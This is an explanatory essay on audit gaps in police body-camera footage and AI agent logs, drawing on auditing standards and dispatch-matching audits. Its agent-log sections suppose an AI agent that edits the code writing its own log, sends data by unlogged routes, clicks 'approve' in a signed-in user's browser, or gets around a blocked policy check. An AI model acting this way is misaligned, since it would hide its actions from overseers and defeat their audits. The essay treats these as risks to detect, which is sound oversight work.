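# Gaps in Body-Camera Footage and in AI Agent Logs: How Audits Find What Was Never Recorded

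## Body cameras, agent logs and the kinds of gap in each

A body-worn camera is a video camera that a police officer wears on the uniform. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a program that runs commands or sends email, and its log is a record of what it did. Investigators consult both kinds of record after something has gone wrong, but each contains only what a person or a piece of software selected for recording. An officer may not have started the camera, or a company may not have turned on logging. An auditor who finds no record of an event therefore has to work out whether it happened without being recorded.

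### A camera over one shift

In 2020, 79 percent of local police officers in the United States worked in departments that used body cameras, according to *Body-Worn Cameras A Decade Later* (2023), a review by the Police Executive Research Forum, a membership organization of police leaders. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has the country's largest program and has equipped more than 29,500 of its members. NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026) describes how the device works.

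The camera goes into standby when the officer turns it on. It films continuously but keeps only the latest 60 seconds, without sound. This stored footage is called the pre-event buffer. Its length varies from place to place; the Illinois General Assembly's *50 ILCS 706/10-20* requires at least 30 seconds.

Activation switches the camera from standby to recording. The officer usually presses a button, but an automatic trigger can also start the recording, as Taser use does in New York. The camera saves the previous minute of buffered video and begins capturing sound, so a typical NYPD video opens with a minute of silence. If the officer never activates the camera, it overwrites the standby footage, according to another department's policy, *Body Worn Camera* (2023). Some newer cameras, however, keep silent, lower-resolution video from the last 18 hours of use, which authorized staff can retrieve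 if the officer did not activate the camera during a critical incident.

Police in Louisville, Kentucky, have body cameras that start recording when an officer draws a firearm. In Concord, North Carolina, a patrol car's siren or a colleague's camera can start an officer's camera. Such triggers are expensive, and the Police Executive Research Forum found that many departments rely on audits and discipline instead.

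The officer ends a recording with the same button, which returns the camera to standby. NYPD cameras have no pause or mute function. At the end of the tour, the officer puts the camera in a dock, which charges it and uploads the videos to cloud storage. The officer should also tag each video with a category, which determines how long the department keeps it. The department keeps "Homicide" videos indefinitely, "Arrest" videos for five years, and all others for 39 months. An arrest video with the wrong tag could be deleted 21 months early.

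### When officers must record, and when they need not

NYPD officers must turn on their body cameras before they begin any "police action", which includes calls for service, vehicle stops, witness canvasses and any enforcement officers initiate themselves. A friendly conversation on the street does not count as police action. The Police Executive Research Forum recommends a similar rule for police departments generally, and says officers should record when in doubt.

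The exceptions mostly protect other people. The NYPD forbids officers to record conversations with confidential informants, interviews with sex-crime victims, or strip searches. The Forum's guidance adds undercover officers, bathrooms and locker rooms, and asks officers to get a crime victim's consent before recording an interview. Many departments have similar rules for hospitals and other medical settings. The Forum would also let officers turn the camera off if a witness will not talk otherwise. A general exception covers moments when turning the camera on would be unsafe, impossible or impractical.

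Under the same guidance, an officer who does not record something that policy required should give the reason on camera or in writing. An auditor then has a note to check against other evidence, rather than only a missing file.

Selective recording seems to be mostly a policy choice and only partly an engineering limit. Most of the departments that the Police Executive Research Forum consulted do not require officers to record every encounter with the public, let alone a whole shift. One reason is privacy, and another is that people may stop volunteering information if every chat with an officer is recorded. Police chiefs also want to show officers that they trust them to know when to record. Storage is a further reason, since Los Angeles police collect 14,000 clips a day. Battery life looks like a weaker reason than it once was, because Illinois requires cameras that can record for at least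 ten hours. The R Street Institute's *Making Federal Body-Worn Cameras Work in Practice* (2026) reports that one bill in Congress would make always-on cameras compulsory for immigration officers.

### How an agent works and who writes its log

An agent works in a loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, starts a message list with the user's message, any stored memory (the user's location, say) and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a weather service and a place. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the list and sends the list back. The model then replies with the next tool call, perhaps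 to write the file. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches its limit on steps.

The model doesn't edit the spreadsheet itself. It produces text and the harness acts on that text, so the harness is the natural place to write the log, and usually the only one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) inspected sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in every one.

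The message list is working memory, and the log is a separate record of whatever the harness's code saves. Dai and colleagues found one widely used harness that saves neither the model replies it rejects nor the fact that it rejected them. The user may see even less than the log contains, depending on the channel and a verbosity setting.

Other parties sometimes hold records of the same events. A company's mail gateway logs the messages that pass through it, and a cloud provider that hosts the model can log the calls to it. An auditor can treat such a log as an independent record if the people and software under audit do not control it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, so someone has to arrange for one.

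Integrity means that a log's entries have not changed since the harness wrote them. Completeness means that every event that should have an entry has one. Zhao takes completeness from a financial auditing standard, which separates it from *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events really happened. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, protects integrity but cannot add an entry that the harness never wrote.

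### Six kinds of gap

Several kinds of gap occur in both body-camera footage and agent logs. Recording may start late, stop early or never start. One participant may not be recording while others are. The system may never capture a certain type of event, or somebody may lose the record afterwards.

On September 6, 2023, a sheriff's deputy in Onondaga County, New York, shot and killed two teenage burglary suspects in a vehicle that was trying to flee, and never activated his body camera. The sheriff said the deputy most likely had no time once he arrived. The Police Executive Research Forum says he could have activated it during the three-mile drive to the scene. Agent logs can also be missing because recording was never turned on. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a service through which companies call AI models, and according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs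 and Amazon S3*, the logging of those calls is off by default. A company that doesn't change the setting gets no such log of its agents' prompts or the models' replies.

An officer who starts recording late usually loses little footage, because the camera's buffer keeps the preceding minute. But the NYPD warns that if the officer forgot to power the camera on at the start of the tour, the video begins only at activation. Bedrock's log has no buffer, so an operator who enables it after a month, perhaps because an incident has raised questions about that month, gets entries only from that day on.

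NYPD officers may stop recording early when a member of the public asks them to, though seldom while a suspect is still at the scene. The camera's buffer keeps the last minute of picture without sound, so if the officer restarts after 15 seconds, only the sound from the break is missing. After a five-minute break, the first four minutes of picture are missing too. On Bedrock, logging runs until someone deletes its configuration, and calls made after that leave no entry.

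When an officer wears no body camera, colleagues' footage can stand in for the missing recording, but only from where the colleagues stood. The immigration officer who shot Renée Good in Minneapolis on January 7, 2026, wore no body camera and filmed part of the encounter on a personal phone. When federal officers shot Alex Pretti in the same city on January 24, several of those present wore cameras, and investigators had more than 30 recordings, according to the R Street Institute.

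An AI agent log may omit the agent that started the task. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent A that hands a task to an agent B. Agent B uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's instruction or the fact that the software picked the add-on during the run, so an investigator could easily blame B and look no further.

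Some events go unrecorded because the system was not designed to record them. Body-camera policies exclude certain events, such as interviews with informants. Nian and colleagues find that retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents rarely appear as identifiable steps in agent logs. For example, a log may show an agent reading customer records and then sending an email, but omit that the agent first tried a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the reworded version. Without those steps, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rule throughout or found a way around it.

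A record can also leave out whole products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers business customers a Compliance API that their compliance staff use to pull records of how employees use Claude. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that the API now includes sessions in those two agent products, which were previously missing. The API still excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. Publishing an exclusion limits the harm, because an auditor can then remove those sessions from the event list, the list of what the record should contain. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell from the record whether sessions are missing or never took place.

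Last, a record can be made and later lost. South Yorkshire Police, in England, deleted 96,174 pieces of body-camera footage on July 26, 2023, and noticed only in August, when storage for the files ran very low. *South Yorkshire Police reprimanded following deletion of body-worn video evidence* (2025), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, links the lost footage to 126 criminal cases, three of which were affected by the loss. The force had copied 95,033 pieces to a new system beforehand, so at least 1,141 were permanently lost, but its record keeping was so poor that it still cannot give the exact number.

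Zhao gives a similar hypothetical case for agents. Company policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, and the server that stores those approvals loses an hour of its log during a storage migration. If an email was sent in that hour, the auditor will find no record of approval but cannot conclude that nobody approved it. Time limits can also leave records unavailable. The export described in Anthropic's *Access audit logs* covers the past 180 days and includes chat identifiers, but not titles or content.

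### Who decides what an agent's log contains

The officer has most of the discretion over what a body camera records and exercises it at every encounter, while at least four parties can have discretion over what an agent's log records.

The designer of the harness decides which types of event the log records for every user. This decision may not be conscious. If a programmer writes no code to save rejected replies, the log won't include them, even if the programmer never thought about auditors.

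The operator, the company or person who deploys the agent, controls the logging settings. On Bedrock, an operator can choose which types of content to log, such as text but not images. Cowork can send events to a company's own monitoring system, but only after an administrator sets up a destination for them, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

Users can sometimes choose a private mode, which may hide a chat from some people but not others. A post on rajeshkumar.xyz, citing Anthropic's help pages, reports that incognito chats on Claude's business plans don't appear in the user's visible history but remain in the organization's exports. This account is second-hand and covers only one product, so an auditor would need to check the equivalent setting in any other.

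An agent may also cause gaps in its own log. Pirch and colleagues study a class of agents, modeled on the open-source program OpenClaw, that can install third-party add-ons or modify their own code. Such an agent could in principle change the code that writes its log, or act by a route that the log does not cover. A missing entry does not prove that it did either. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, a mail gateway lists four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's log lists only three, even though it is signed and hash-chained and passes verification. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside the logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have been using the same account. To find out, the auditor needs a further record, such as the gateway's note of which program sent the message.

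## What can be inferred from a record whose author chose what to record

The unexplained fourth email comes from Zhao's small formal theory of what an auditor can conclude when the audited party wrote some of the records. The theory deals with claims that every action of some kind followed a rule, such as a firm's claim that a person approves every external email its agent sends.

### Three possible verdicts

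Before anyone opens a record, the claim must specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that will decide it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage. In Zhao's example, the firm's loose statement about approval becomes the narrower claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a *grant* for each such email. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

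The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one email broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every email the claim covers, and each of those emails followed the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

Some violations consist of the absence of something, such as permission. To show that nobody approved an email, an auditor needs a complete log of approvals for the period. Similarly, South Yorkshire Police deleted footage in July 2023, so the lack of a video from before that date does not show that the officer failed to record.

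Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. For example, if a log of 10,000 emails omits the recipients, an auditor cannot tell from it whether any of the emails went outside the firm.

### Why an agent's own log cannot support such a claim

Zhao's proofs make several assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action but never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as the team that runs the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through its system, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those entries. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

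A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The central lemma is that if two worlds have the same records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule uses only the records, so it gives the same verdict in both worlds. That verdict cannot be "supported", because the claim is false in one world, or "contradicted", because it is true in the other, so it must be "undecidable".

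Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two emails, both with valid grants. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out, so the auditor cannot support the claim. Zhao's corollary on coverage states the general result that no sound rule ever returns "supported" if a violating action could always have taken place without changing the independent records.

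Signatures and hash chains cannot reveal an email that the audited party never entered in the log, even if an outside party holds a checkpoint of the chain (a copy of its fingerprint at some date). The log passes verification whether or not the email was sent. When Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log, a hash chain flagged none. The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the audited party recorded an approval, or if the independent records omit a detail such as the recipient, the records could be identical whether or not a person gave that approval.

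An auditor needs far less evidence to contradict a claim than to establish it. One email without a grant refutes the claim that every email had one, provided the grant log is complete, no matter how many other records are missing. Because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing, the email must have been sent, and a complete grant log would have contained its grant. Likewise, the unrecorded shooting in Onondaga County refutes any claim that the sheriff's deputies recorded all their shootings in 2023, which no number of videos of other incidents could have established.

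### The four emails

The invented March records come from three writers: the agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway.

The email labeled tx-19 met the policy. The agent's log lists a grant for it. The server recorded a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment.

The agent's log for tx-23 contains a confirmation that a user supposedly clicked in the agent's own chat window, but the confirmation doesn't identify a grant. The gateway delivered the email to an outside address, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers it. So tx-23 contradicts the March claim. The confirmation doesn't change this, because P-7 requires a grant and the agent's interface wrote the confirmation itself. The records show only that the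 email was sent without a grant, and the user may well have wanted it sent.

The server also has no grant for the fourth email, which is missing from the agent's log. Its verdict is "undecidable" because the gateway does not show who sent it, even though the missing log entry makes it look like a second and more suspicious violation. If the gateway had identified the agent as the sender, this email alone would have contradicted the claim.

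Without tx-23, the claim would still lack support. The auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's March log to a grant.

### Tracing in two directions

The direction of that last check matters because auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence for auditors of listed US companies, treats the two as separate claims.

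An auditor tests occurrence by picking an entry in the books and looking for the event, and tests completeness by starting with evidence of an event and looking for the entry. Masomo Msingi, a site with accountancy study notes, gives the example of a stock count. Picking items from the inventory records and finding them in the warehouse shows that the recorded stock exists, while picking items in the warehouse and finding them in the records shows that the records are complete.

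An auditor who checks a thousand emails from the agent's log against the gateway's records may take false comfort from a clean result, because the sample cannot include any email the log omits. Fieldguide, an audit software company, says ledgers have the same problem, since an unrecorded item leaves no entry to test. Mistakes of this kind also occur in ordinary accounting, and ACCA, a professional body for accountants, calls completeness a common issue in its reviews of audits.

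A police supervisor who reviews a random sample of body-camera videos may learn a lot about how officers behave on camera. To find out whether officers switch their cameras on, the supervisor has to start from something other than the videos, such as a list of dispatches.

### Where the assumptions are weak

The model depends heavily on its independent writer. In the email example, the same firm owns the agent, the gateway and the authorization server. The IT department exports one log for the auditor and the identity team exports the other, so "independent" only means that a different team is responsible. This separation is better than none, but a manager with authority over all three teams could undo it.

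The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company generally more reliable than internal evidence, and evidence the auditor obtains directly more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. If a company passes on electronic information it received from outside, the PCAOB says the auditor should find out how the company received and processed it, and test either whether the company modified it or the controls over it. An auditor of AI agents could likewise query the gateway directly instead of accepting an exported file.

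Even an honest gateway records only what passes through it. An agent that can run commands might upload the attachment to a file-sharing site, which would leave no trace in the mail log. Zhao lists "that no action bypassed every recorded path" among the things an auditor cannot establish. The corollaries give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for support.

The verdict on tx-23 depends on the assumption that the audited party never invents an action. The gateway shows only that the email left a shared account, and the agent's own log entry establishes who sent it. Few people would forge evidence against themselves, but if a software fault could produce a false entry, the sender of tx-23 would be as uncertain as the sender of the fourth email.

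The assumption about approvals may be the least safe. An agent that controls a user's browser could click "approve" while the user is signed in. The server would then accurately record an approval from that account, but the account holder would not know about it.

The auditor needs a complete grant log to prove that a grant is missing, and further evidence to show that the log is complete. That evidence needs checking too, so at some point the auditor has to trust a record without verifying it.

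Finally, the claim is equally "undecidable" whether the gateway was down for a minute in March or for three weeks. The lemma establishes only whether a violation is possible, while professional auditors also ask how large the unseen part could be. They use sampling and materiality to answer that, which Zhao leaves aside, but statisticians who study missing data have a way to quantify it.

### How far a recorded rate can be from the true one

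Suppose policy required police officers to record 100 encounters, and they recorded 28. (These figures are invented.) A reviewer watches the 28 videos and finds that an officer broke the rules in 2 of them, so the violation rate in the recorded encounters is about 7 percent.

The true rate combines the recorded encounters with the unrecorded ones:

true rate = (28/100 × 2/28) + (72/100 × rate among the unrecorded)

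The first part, from the recorded encounters, is 2 percent. The rate among the 72 unrecorded encounters cannot be determined from the videos and could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The true overall rate is therefore between 2 percent, if none of the 72 involved a violation, and 74 percent, if all of them did.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives this range for missing data in general. Its width always equals the share of cases that are missing, here 72 points. Economists call its two ends *worst-case bounds* because they involve no assumptions and so give the widest range that fits the data (Molinari 2020, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*). Collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow the range. With 10,000 encounters, 2,800 videos and 200 violations, it is still 2 to 74 percent.

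To get from this range to the single figure of 7 percent, one has to assume that whether an officer records has nothing to do with whether the officer breaks a rule. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. It would hold if a coin toss controlled the camera. Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments, and it seems particularly doubtful when the person who operates the camera is the one it might incriminate. A modest departure from it changes the answer a good deal:

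| Assumption about the 100 encounters | Encounters with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 to 74 |
| Officers record violations twice as often as clean encounters | about 4 |
| Officers record both equally often | about 7 |
| Officers record clean encounters twice as often as violations | about 13 |
| Officers record clean encounters five times as often as violations | about 28 |

Selective recording can bias the footage in either direction. Officers might switch on their cameras mainly when an encounter starts to go wrong, and the videos would then overstate how often that happens.

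Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a similar approach for surveys in 1954, later dismissed the resulting bounds as too wide to be useful. In the example, the width is useful because it shows that applying the 7 percent violation rate from 28 videos to all 100 encounters relies mostly on assumptions about the unrecorded ones. Bounds become tight when few cases are missing. If the officers had recorded 97 of the 100 encounters and the reviewer had found 2 violations, the true rate would lie between 2 and 5 percent.

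Independent records also narrow the range. If the reviewer obtains security-camera footage of 36 of the 72 unrecorded encounters and finds 6 more violations, there are now 8 known violations, and 36 encounters remain unknown. The range therefore shrinks to between 8 and 44 percent.

An easier way to narrow the range is to use data from another precinct. Suppose a second precinct recorded 90 of its 100 encounters, and 9 of those recordings show violations, so its true violation rate is between 9 and 19 percent. If both precincts have the same true rate, the first precinct's rate must also be in that range. But officers in a precinct that rarely records may well behave differently. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a tradeoff Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

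All of these calculations require the total number, 100. An operator who has 28 session logs from an agent can calculate the same bounds only if they also know that the agent ran 100 sessions.

### What police stop records leave out

Researchers who study racial bias in policing often don't know how many people officers noticed, because police departments record the people officers stop but not those they notice and let pass. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that this omission can hide discrimination or even reverse its apparent direction.

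In a hypothetical example, officers encounter 1,000 white and 1,000 nonwhite civilians. The two groups behave identically, with 50 people in each committing an assault and 150 jaywalking. Officers stop everyone who commits an assault, but only nonwhite jaywalkers. They use force in 40 percent of assault stops and 4 percent of jaywalking stops, regardless of race.

The stop records then contain 50 white civilians, 20 of whom experienced force, and 200 nonwhite civilians, 26 of whom did. Among all civilians, stopped or not, force was used on 20 of every 1,000 who were white and 26 of every 1,000 who were nonwhite, and the extra 6 experienced it only because officers stopped them for jaywalking. But force appears in 40 percent of white stops and 13 percent of nonwhite stops, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that the police are biased against white people. Controlling for location or time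 of day would not fix the comparison unless the records also included what led officers to stop someone.

Knox and colleagues reanalyzed New York stop records from 2003 to 2013. If bias in the decision to stop is ignored, an estimated 10 percent of the force against Black and Hispanic civilians is due to discrimination. Correcting for that bias raises the estimate to 39 percent. The corrected figure depends on an outside estimate of how many stops of minority civilians would not have happened if the person had been white. A *Corrigendum* concerns the values used for that outside estimate in a table of separate results for Black and Hispanic civilians, and an *Erratum* corrects the description of one result in that table.

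They also assume that stops which happen only because of race are, on average, no more likely to involve force than stops that would have happened anyway. This fits a case where the first kind of stop is for jaywalking and the second is for assault. The assumption would fail if the officers most inclined to make racially biased stops were also the quickest to use force. The stop records might then overstate discrimination in the use of force.

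The size of the correction is uncertain for another reason. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (a different Zhao from the one who wrote about agents), compared the risk of force for Black and white civilians in the same New York data. In the stop records alone, the risk was 29 percent higher for Black civilians. The researchers then multiplied this risk ratio of 1.29 by a *bias factor*, the odds that a recorded stop involves a minority civilian divided by the odds that any encounter does. If minorities make up 80 percent of stops but 25 percent of encounters, the factor is 4 divided by 1/3, or 12.

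Nobody had counted encounters, so the study used population and survey data instead. The adjusted risk came out between 13.6 and 32.3 times as high for Black civilians, depending on the dataset. The study calls these datasets crude approximations, and I would trust the direction of the change much more than its size.

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) makes the opposing case. It considers a prosecutor who reads police reports on arrested people and decides whom to charge. The arrests may be biased, but the prosecutor perceives a person's race after the arrest. A researcher who has everything the prosecutor read could measure bias in the charging decision alone by comparing similar files that differ in race. This requires *subset ignorability*: among arrested people whose files are alike, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor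 would have decided if the person had seemed Black, or had seemed white.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reply in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that this condition is implausible for the use of force. The same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and an unrecorded suspicion can influence both decisions. If race also affects the stop, the condition holds only when separate biases happen to cancel exactly. Gaebler and colleagues concede that force by a single officer is hard to study this way.

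The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Selected records can support conclusions about a later decision by someone else who worked from the same records, such as a supervisor who disciplines officers after watching their videos. They are much weaker evidence about the person who selected them, such as an officer who controls the camera or a user who switches an agent to a private mode for a delicate task. A gap is less likely to depend on what the agent did in a given session if it exists because an administrator left a logging setting off months earlier.

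The problem remains in later work. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) also treats New York's recorded stops as a non-random subset of encounters, and uses sensitivity analysis to account for uncertainty about its assumptions.

The corrections by Knox and colleagues and by Zhao, Keele and colleagues also require the stop records to include every encounter in which police used force. Knox and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the NYPD's reporting requirement, journalists and the spread of cameras, though they accept that officers are more likely to leave lesser force unreported. Zhao, Keele and colleagues see no major concern in New York because officers there must report all stops. But a duty to report is not evidence that officers comply. To check whether they do, an auditor needs a list of encounters from a source other than the officers.

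## Audits that check footage against dispatch records

When someone calls the police for help, the dispatch system records the time, the place and the officers who went, whether or not any of them switched on a camera. Auditors in several places have used these records to look for a video of each event. The share of events with no footage ranged from a tenth to almost three quarters.

### Matching jobs to videos in Victoria

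The clearest account of the method is *Managing Body-Worn Cameras* (2022), from Australia. In it, the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, which audits public bodies for the state's parliament, tested whether Victoria Police officers had recorded what the rules required. The force has more than 10,000 cameras, and its officers must record arrests, searches, vehicle stops and any dispatched job that involves contact with the public. The force changed the main rule from "should" to "must" in December 2020, and the auditors chose March 2021 as a fairly ordinary month after that change.

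The auditors took their event list from the electronic Patrol Duty Return (ePDR), which shows each job dispatched by emergency call takers or police stations and the officers who attended. Officers add details of what they did, and supervisors sign off the record. The auditors obtained 228,321 job records for the month and the details of 228,144 videos.

These totals are almost equal, but officers could still have left many jobs unrecorded. A job with three officers can produce three videos while the next job produces none, and officers also film encounters they weren't dispatched to. The auditors therefore had to match individual jobs to individual videos.

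Victoria Police had started labeling each video with the dispatch number of its job, but it did not enforce the practice. Only 51 percent of video files had a number, so auditors could not match all the footage to dispatch records by number. McAteer (2022), the audit office's lead data scientist, helped design the test. In *Managing Body-Worn Cameras (audit report)*, McAteer calls the solution a "fuzzy" join, meaning that two records can match without agreeing exactly.

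The auditors split each job into one record per attending officer so they could test each person's compliance. They then looked for a matching video within a window of time, because a video may not start at a time listed in the job record. Suppose a dispatcher sends an officer to a job at 2:05, and the officer starts the camera on arrival at 2:20 and updates the job record at 3:10. A search for a video that starts at exactly 2:05 or 3:10 would find nothing. The window has to be wide enough that recorded jobs don't look unrecorded, but narrow enough that a video of the officer's previous job isn't counted as a video of this one.

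After consulting Victoria Police, the auditors excluded the types of job that they judged would not involve contact that officers had to record. They drew a random sample of 140 jobs from the rest. Officers had attended these jobs 308 times, counting each officer at each job separately. The auditors checked possible matches between footage and dispatch records by hand and worked with the police to find any matches they had missed.

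Officers failed to record at 16.4 percent of the attendances where the rules required it (95 percent confidence interval, 12.2 to 21.8 percent). At 9.9 percent of jobs, none of the officers recorded (5.6 to 16.7 percent). The Victorian Auditor-General's Office calculated both intervals from the sample alone, so they account for chance in random sampling but not for mistakes in matching or in deciding which jobs required a recording.

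Officers in Victoria usually patrol in groups of two or more, so one officer's video can make up for a colleague's failure to record. If two officers each failed to record 16.4 percent of the time, independently, both would fail at about 3 percent of jobs. The auditors found no footage for 9.9 percent. Unless many of the sampled jobs had only one officer, failures seem to happen together, which makes a colleague's camera a weaker backup than it appears. Officers at the same job may be making the same judgment about whether it needs recording.

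Victoria Police set a target of 80 percent compliance in 2019 but repeatedly warned in its project reports that it had no accurate way to measure compliance, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office. The audit's estimate of 83.6 percent suggests that the force had met its target, although the interval, from 78.2 to 87.8 percent, extends below 80 percent.

### The same check in four American cities

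Kansas City, Missouri, finished giving cameras to its patrol divisions in April 2021. In *Police Body-Worn Camera Use Generally Follows Policy, Some Opportunities for Improvement* (2022), the Kansas City Office of the City Auditor sampled 698 of the 102,569 dispatches from that July and August and found no video for 137 of them, or 19.6 percent (interval 15.9 to 23.3 percent). The auditors had excluded canceled calls and officers without cameras, such as those in the helicopter unit, and the department could not explain the remaining gaps. The dispatch system had classed 56 of the 137 dispatches as present or potential danger.

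For *Atlanta Police Department Body-Worn Cameras* (2018), the Atlanta City Auditor's Office compared whole databases instead of a sample. It searched 276,309 videos for matches to 525,977 calls dispatched from November 2017 to May 2018. The auditors matched calls to videos by case number, which the dispatcher assigns to the call and the officer adds to the video at the end of the shift. They found no matching video for 354,474 calls, so officers had recorded 33 percent.

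If an officer leaves the case number off a video, the recorded call looks unrecorded. About 10 percent of Atlanta's videos had no case number, but labeling errors cannot explain most of the gap. Even if every video had belonged to a different call, the videos would have covered only 53 percent of the calls.

The Atlanta list also included canceled calls and calls that needed no police action, such as a request for directions. Police staff told the auditors they would expect video for 80 percent of dispatched calls. If 80 percent of the calls needed recording, officers recorded at most 41 percent of those.

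A later audit found that Atlanta officers recorded 88 percent of encounters in 2024, according to *Audit* (2025), an article from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The article dates the earlier 33 percent to November 2016 through June 2018, the whole audit period, but the comparison with dispatches covered only seven months of it. In 2018, officers had to start their cameras by hand. By the later audit, the cameras also started automatically when a firearm was unholstered or when emergency lights or sirens were on nearby. The exact improvement depends on whether both audits excluded the same calls, but it looks large, since even the generous figure of 41 percent for the earlier audit is less than half of 88.

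The New York City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, reports in *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) that the NYPD could not find footage for 4,319 of just over 12,000 sampled 911 dispatches, or 36 percent. Officers had started recording late or stopped early in 1,436 of the 7,797 available videos, or 18 percent. Only a little over half of the sampled dispatches therefore had a video of the whole encounter.

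Not all of the 4,319 were violations. The comptroller recommended that future dispatch reviews leave out events that officers don't have to record and include others instead, which implies that earlier reviews had included such events. The comptroller also told the department to make sure all patrol officers receive cameras immediately, so some officers may not have had one.

Philadelphia's Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026), an independent civilian agency, used a different event list. It audited four police districts by sampling officers' incident reports, which cover offenses, arrests, complaints and other services that require police action.

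The worst result came from the 22nd District, in North Philadelphia. Tooley and Zajac's *BWC Audit Report 22nd District* describes a random sample of 125 reports from April and June 2025. Officers should have recorded the encounters in 83 of those reports, but they recorded only 23, or 28 percent. The 60 unrecorded encounters included several domestic incidents and four dispatches for a person with a weapon. With 72 percent of the encounters unrecorded, the worst-case bounds on any rate of misconduct would be 72 percentage points apart.

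The commission had planned to examine one month, as it did elsewhere, but added a second because it found so few recordings from the first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Police officers in North Philadelphia's 22nd District failed to record nearly three-quarters*. Officers recorded 62 percent of required encounters in the 18th District and 73 percent in the 15th. They recorded 88 percent in the 24th, but that audit covered only vehicle stops.

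An officer may have recorded a stop even if the first search finds no footage. Tooley and Zajac's *BWC Audit Report 24th District* explains that the police evidence unit supplied videos for 61 of the 73 stops, and the auditors found videos for three more by checking the paper reports. This second search raised the district's share of stops with footage from 84 to 88 percent. A similar search in the 22nd District found no more videos.

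### Why a sample of existing videos cannot reveal a missing one

Many departments check their officers' camera use without a list of events to compare the footage against. The NYPD tells sergeants in every precinct to pick five of their officers' videos at random each month, watch them and fill in a worksheet. The department could not produce the worksheets for 87 of the 165 months that auditors requested, according to the NYC Comptroller's press release *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025; FOIL is the state's Freedom of Information Law).

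The missing worksheets show a lack of diligence, but even a perfect set would not have revealed the missing footage. At most, a sergeant might notice a second officer in a video and ask for that officer's recording.

Philadelphia's audits show how misleading the existing videos can be, because the auditors measured both whether officers recorded and how well they did so:

| Philadelphia district | Required encounters with footage | Videos that covered the whole encounter |
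|---|---|---|
| 22nd | 28% (23 of 83) | 91% (30 of 33) |
| 18th | 62% (38 of 61) | 87% (54 of 62) |
| 24th (vehicle stops only) | 88% (64 of 73) | 61% (73 of 119) |

A reviewer who saw only the videos would rank the 22nd District first and the 24th last, but ranking the districts by how often officers recorded reverses the order. The two measures describe different failures, and a good score on one is no evidence about the other. The Citizens Police Oversight Commission concluded that officers in the 22nd District routinely failed to activate their cameras but operated them correctly once they were on.

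The same bias can affect an audit that starts from an event list. The report on the 22nd District gives a separate "officer compliance" rate of 65 percent, because 34 of the 52 officers whom the auditors saw wearing cameras had recorded. But the auditors could see officers only in incidents that somebody had filmed, so the 52 exclude the officers at the 60 unrecorded encounters. Each of those encounters had at least one officer, and adding one officer with a camera for each would lower the rate to 30 percent.

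Toronto's police audited their own use of body cameras in June 2023. The broadcaster CBC obtained the results through a freedom of information request, and the academics Christopher Schneider and Erick Laming describe them on the news site rabble.ca. The audit covered 254 recordings: 90 from calls for service, 90 from other encounters and 74 from uses of force. In 21 cases, or 8 percent, an officer had failed to activate a camera and had no justification.

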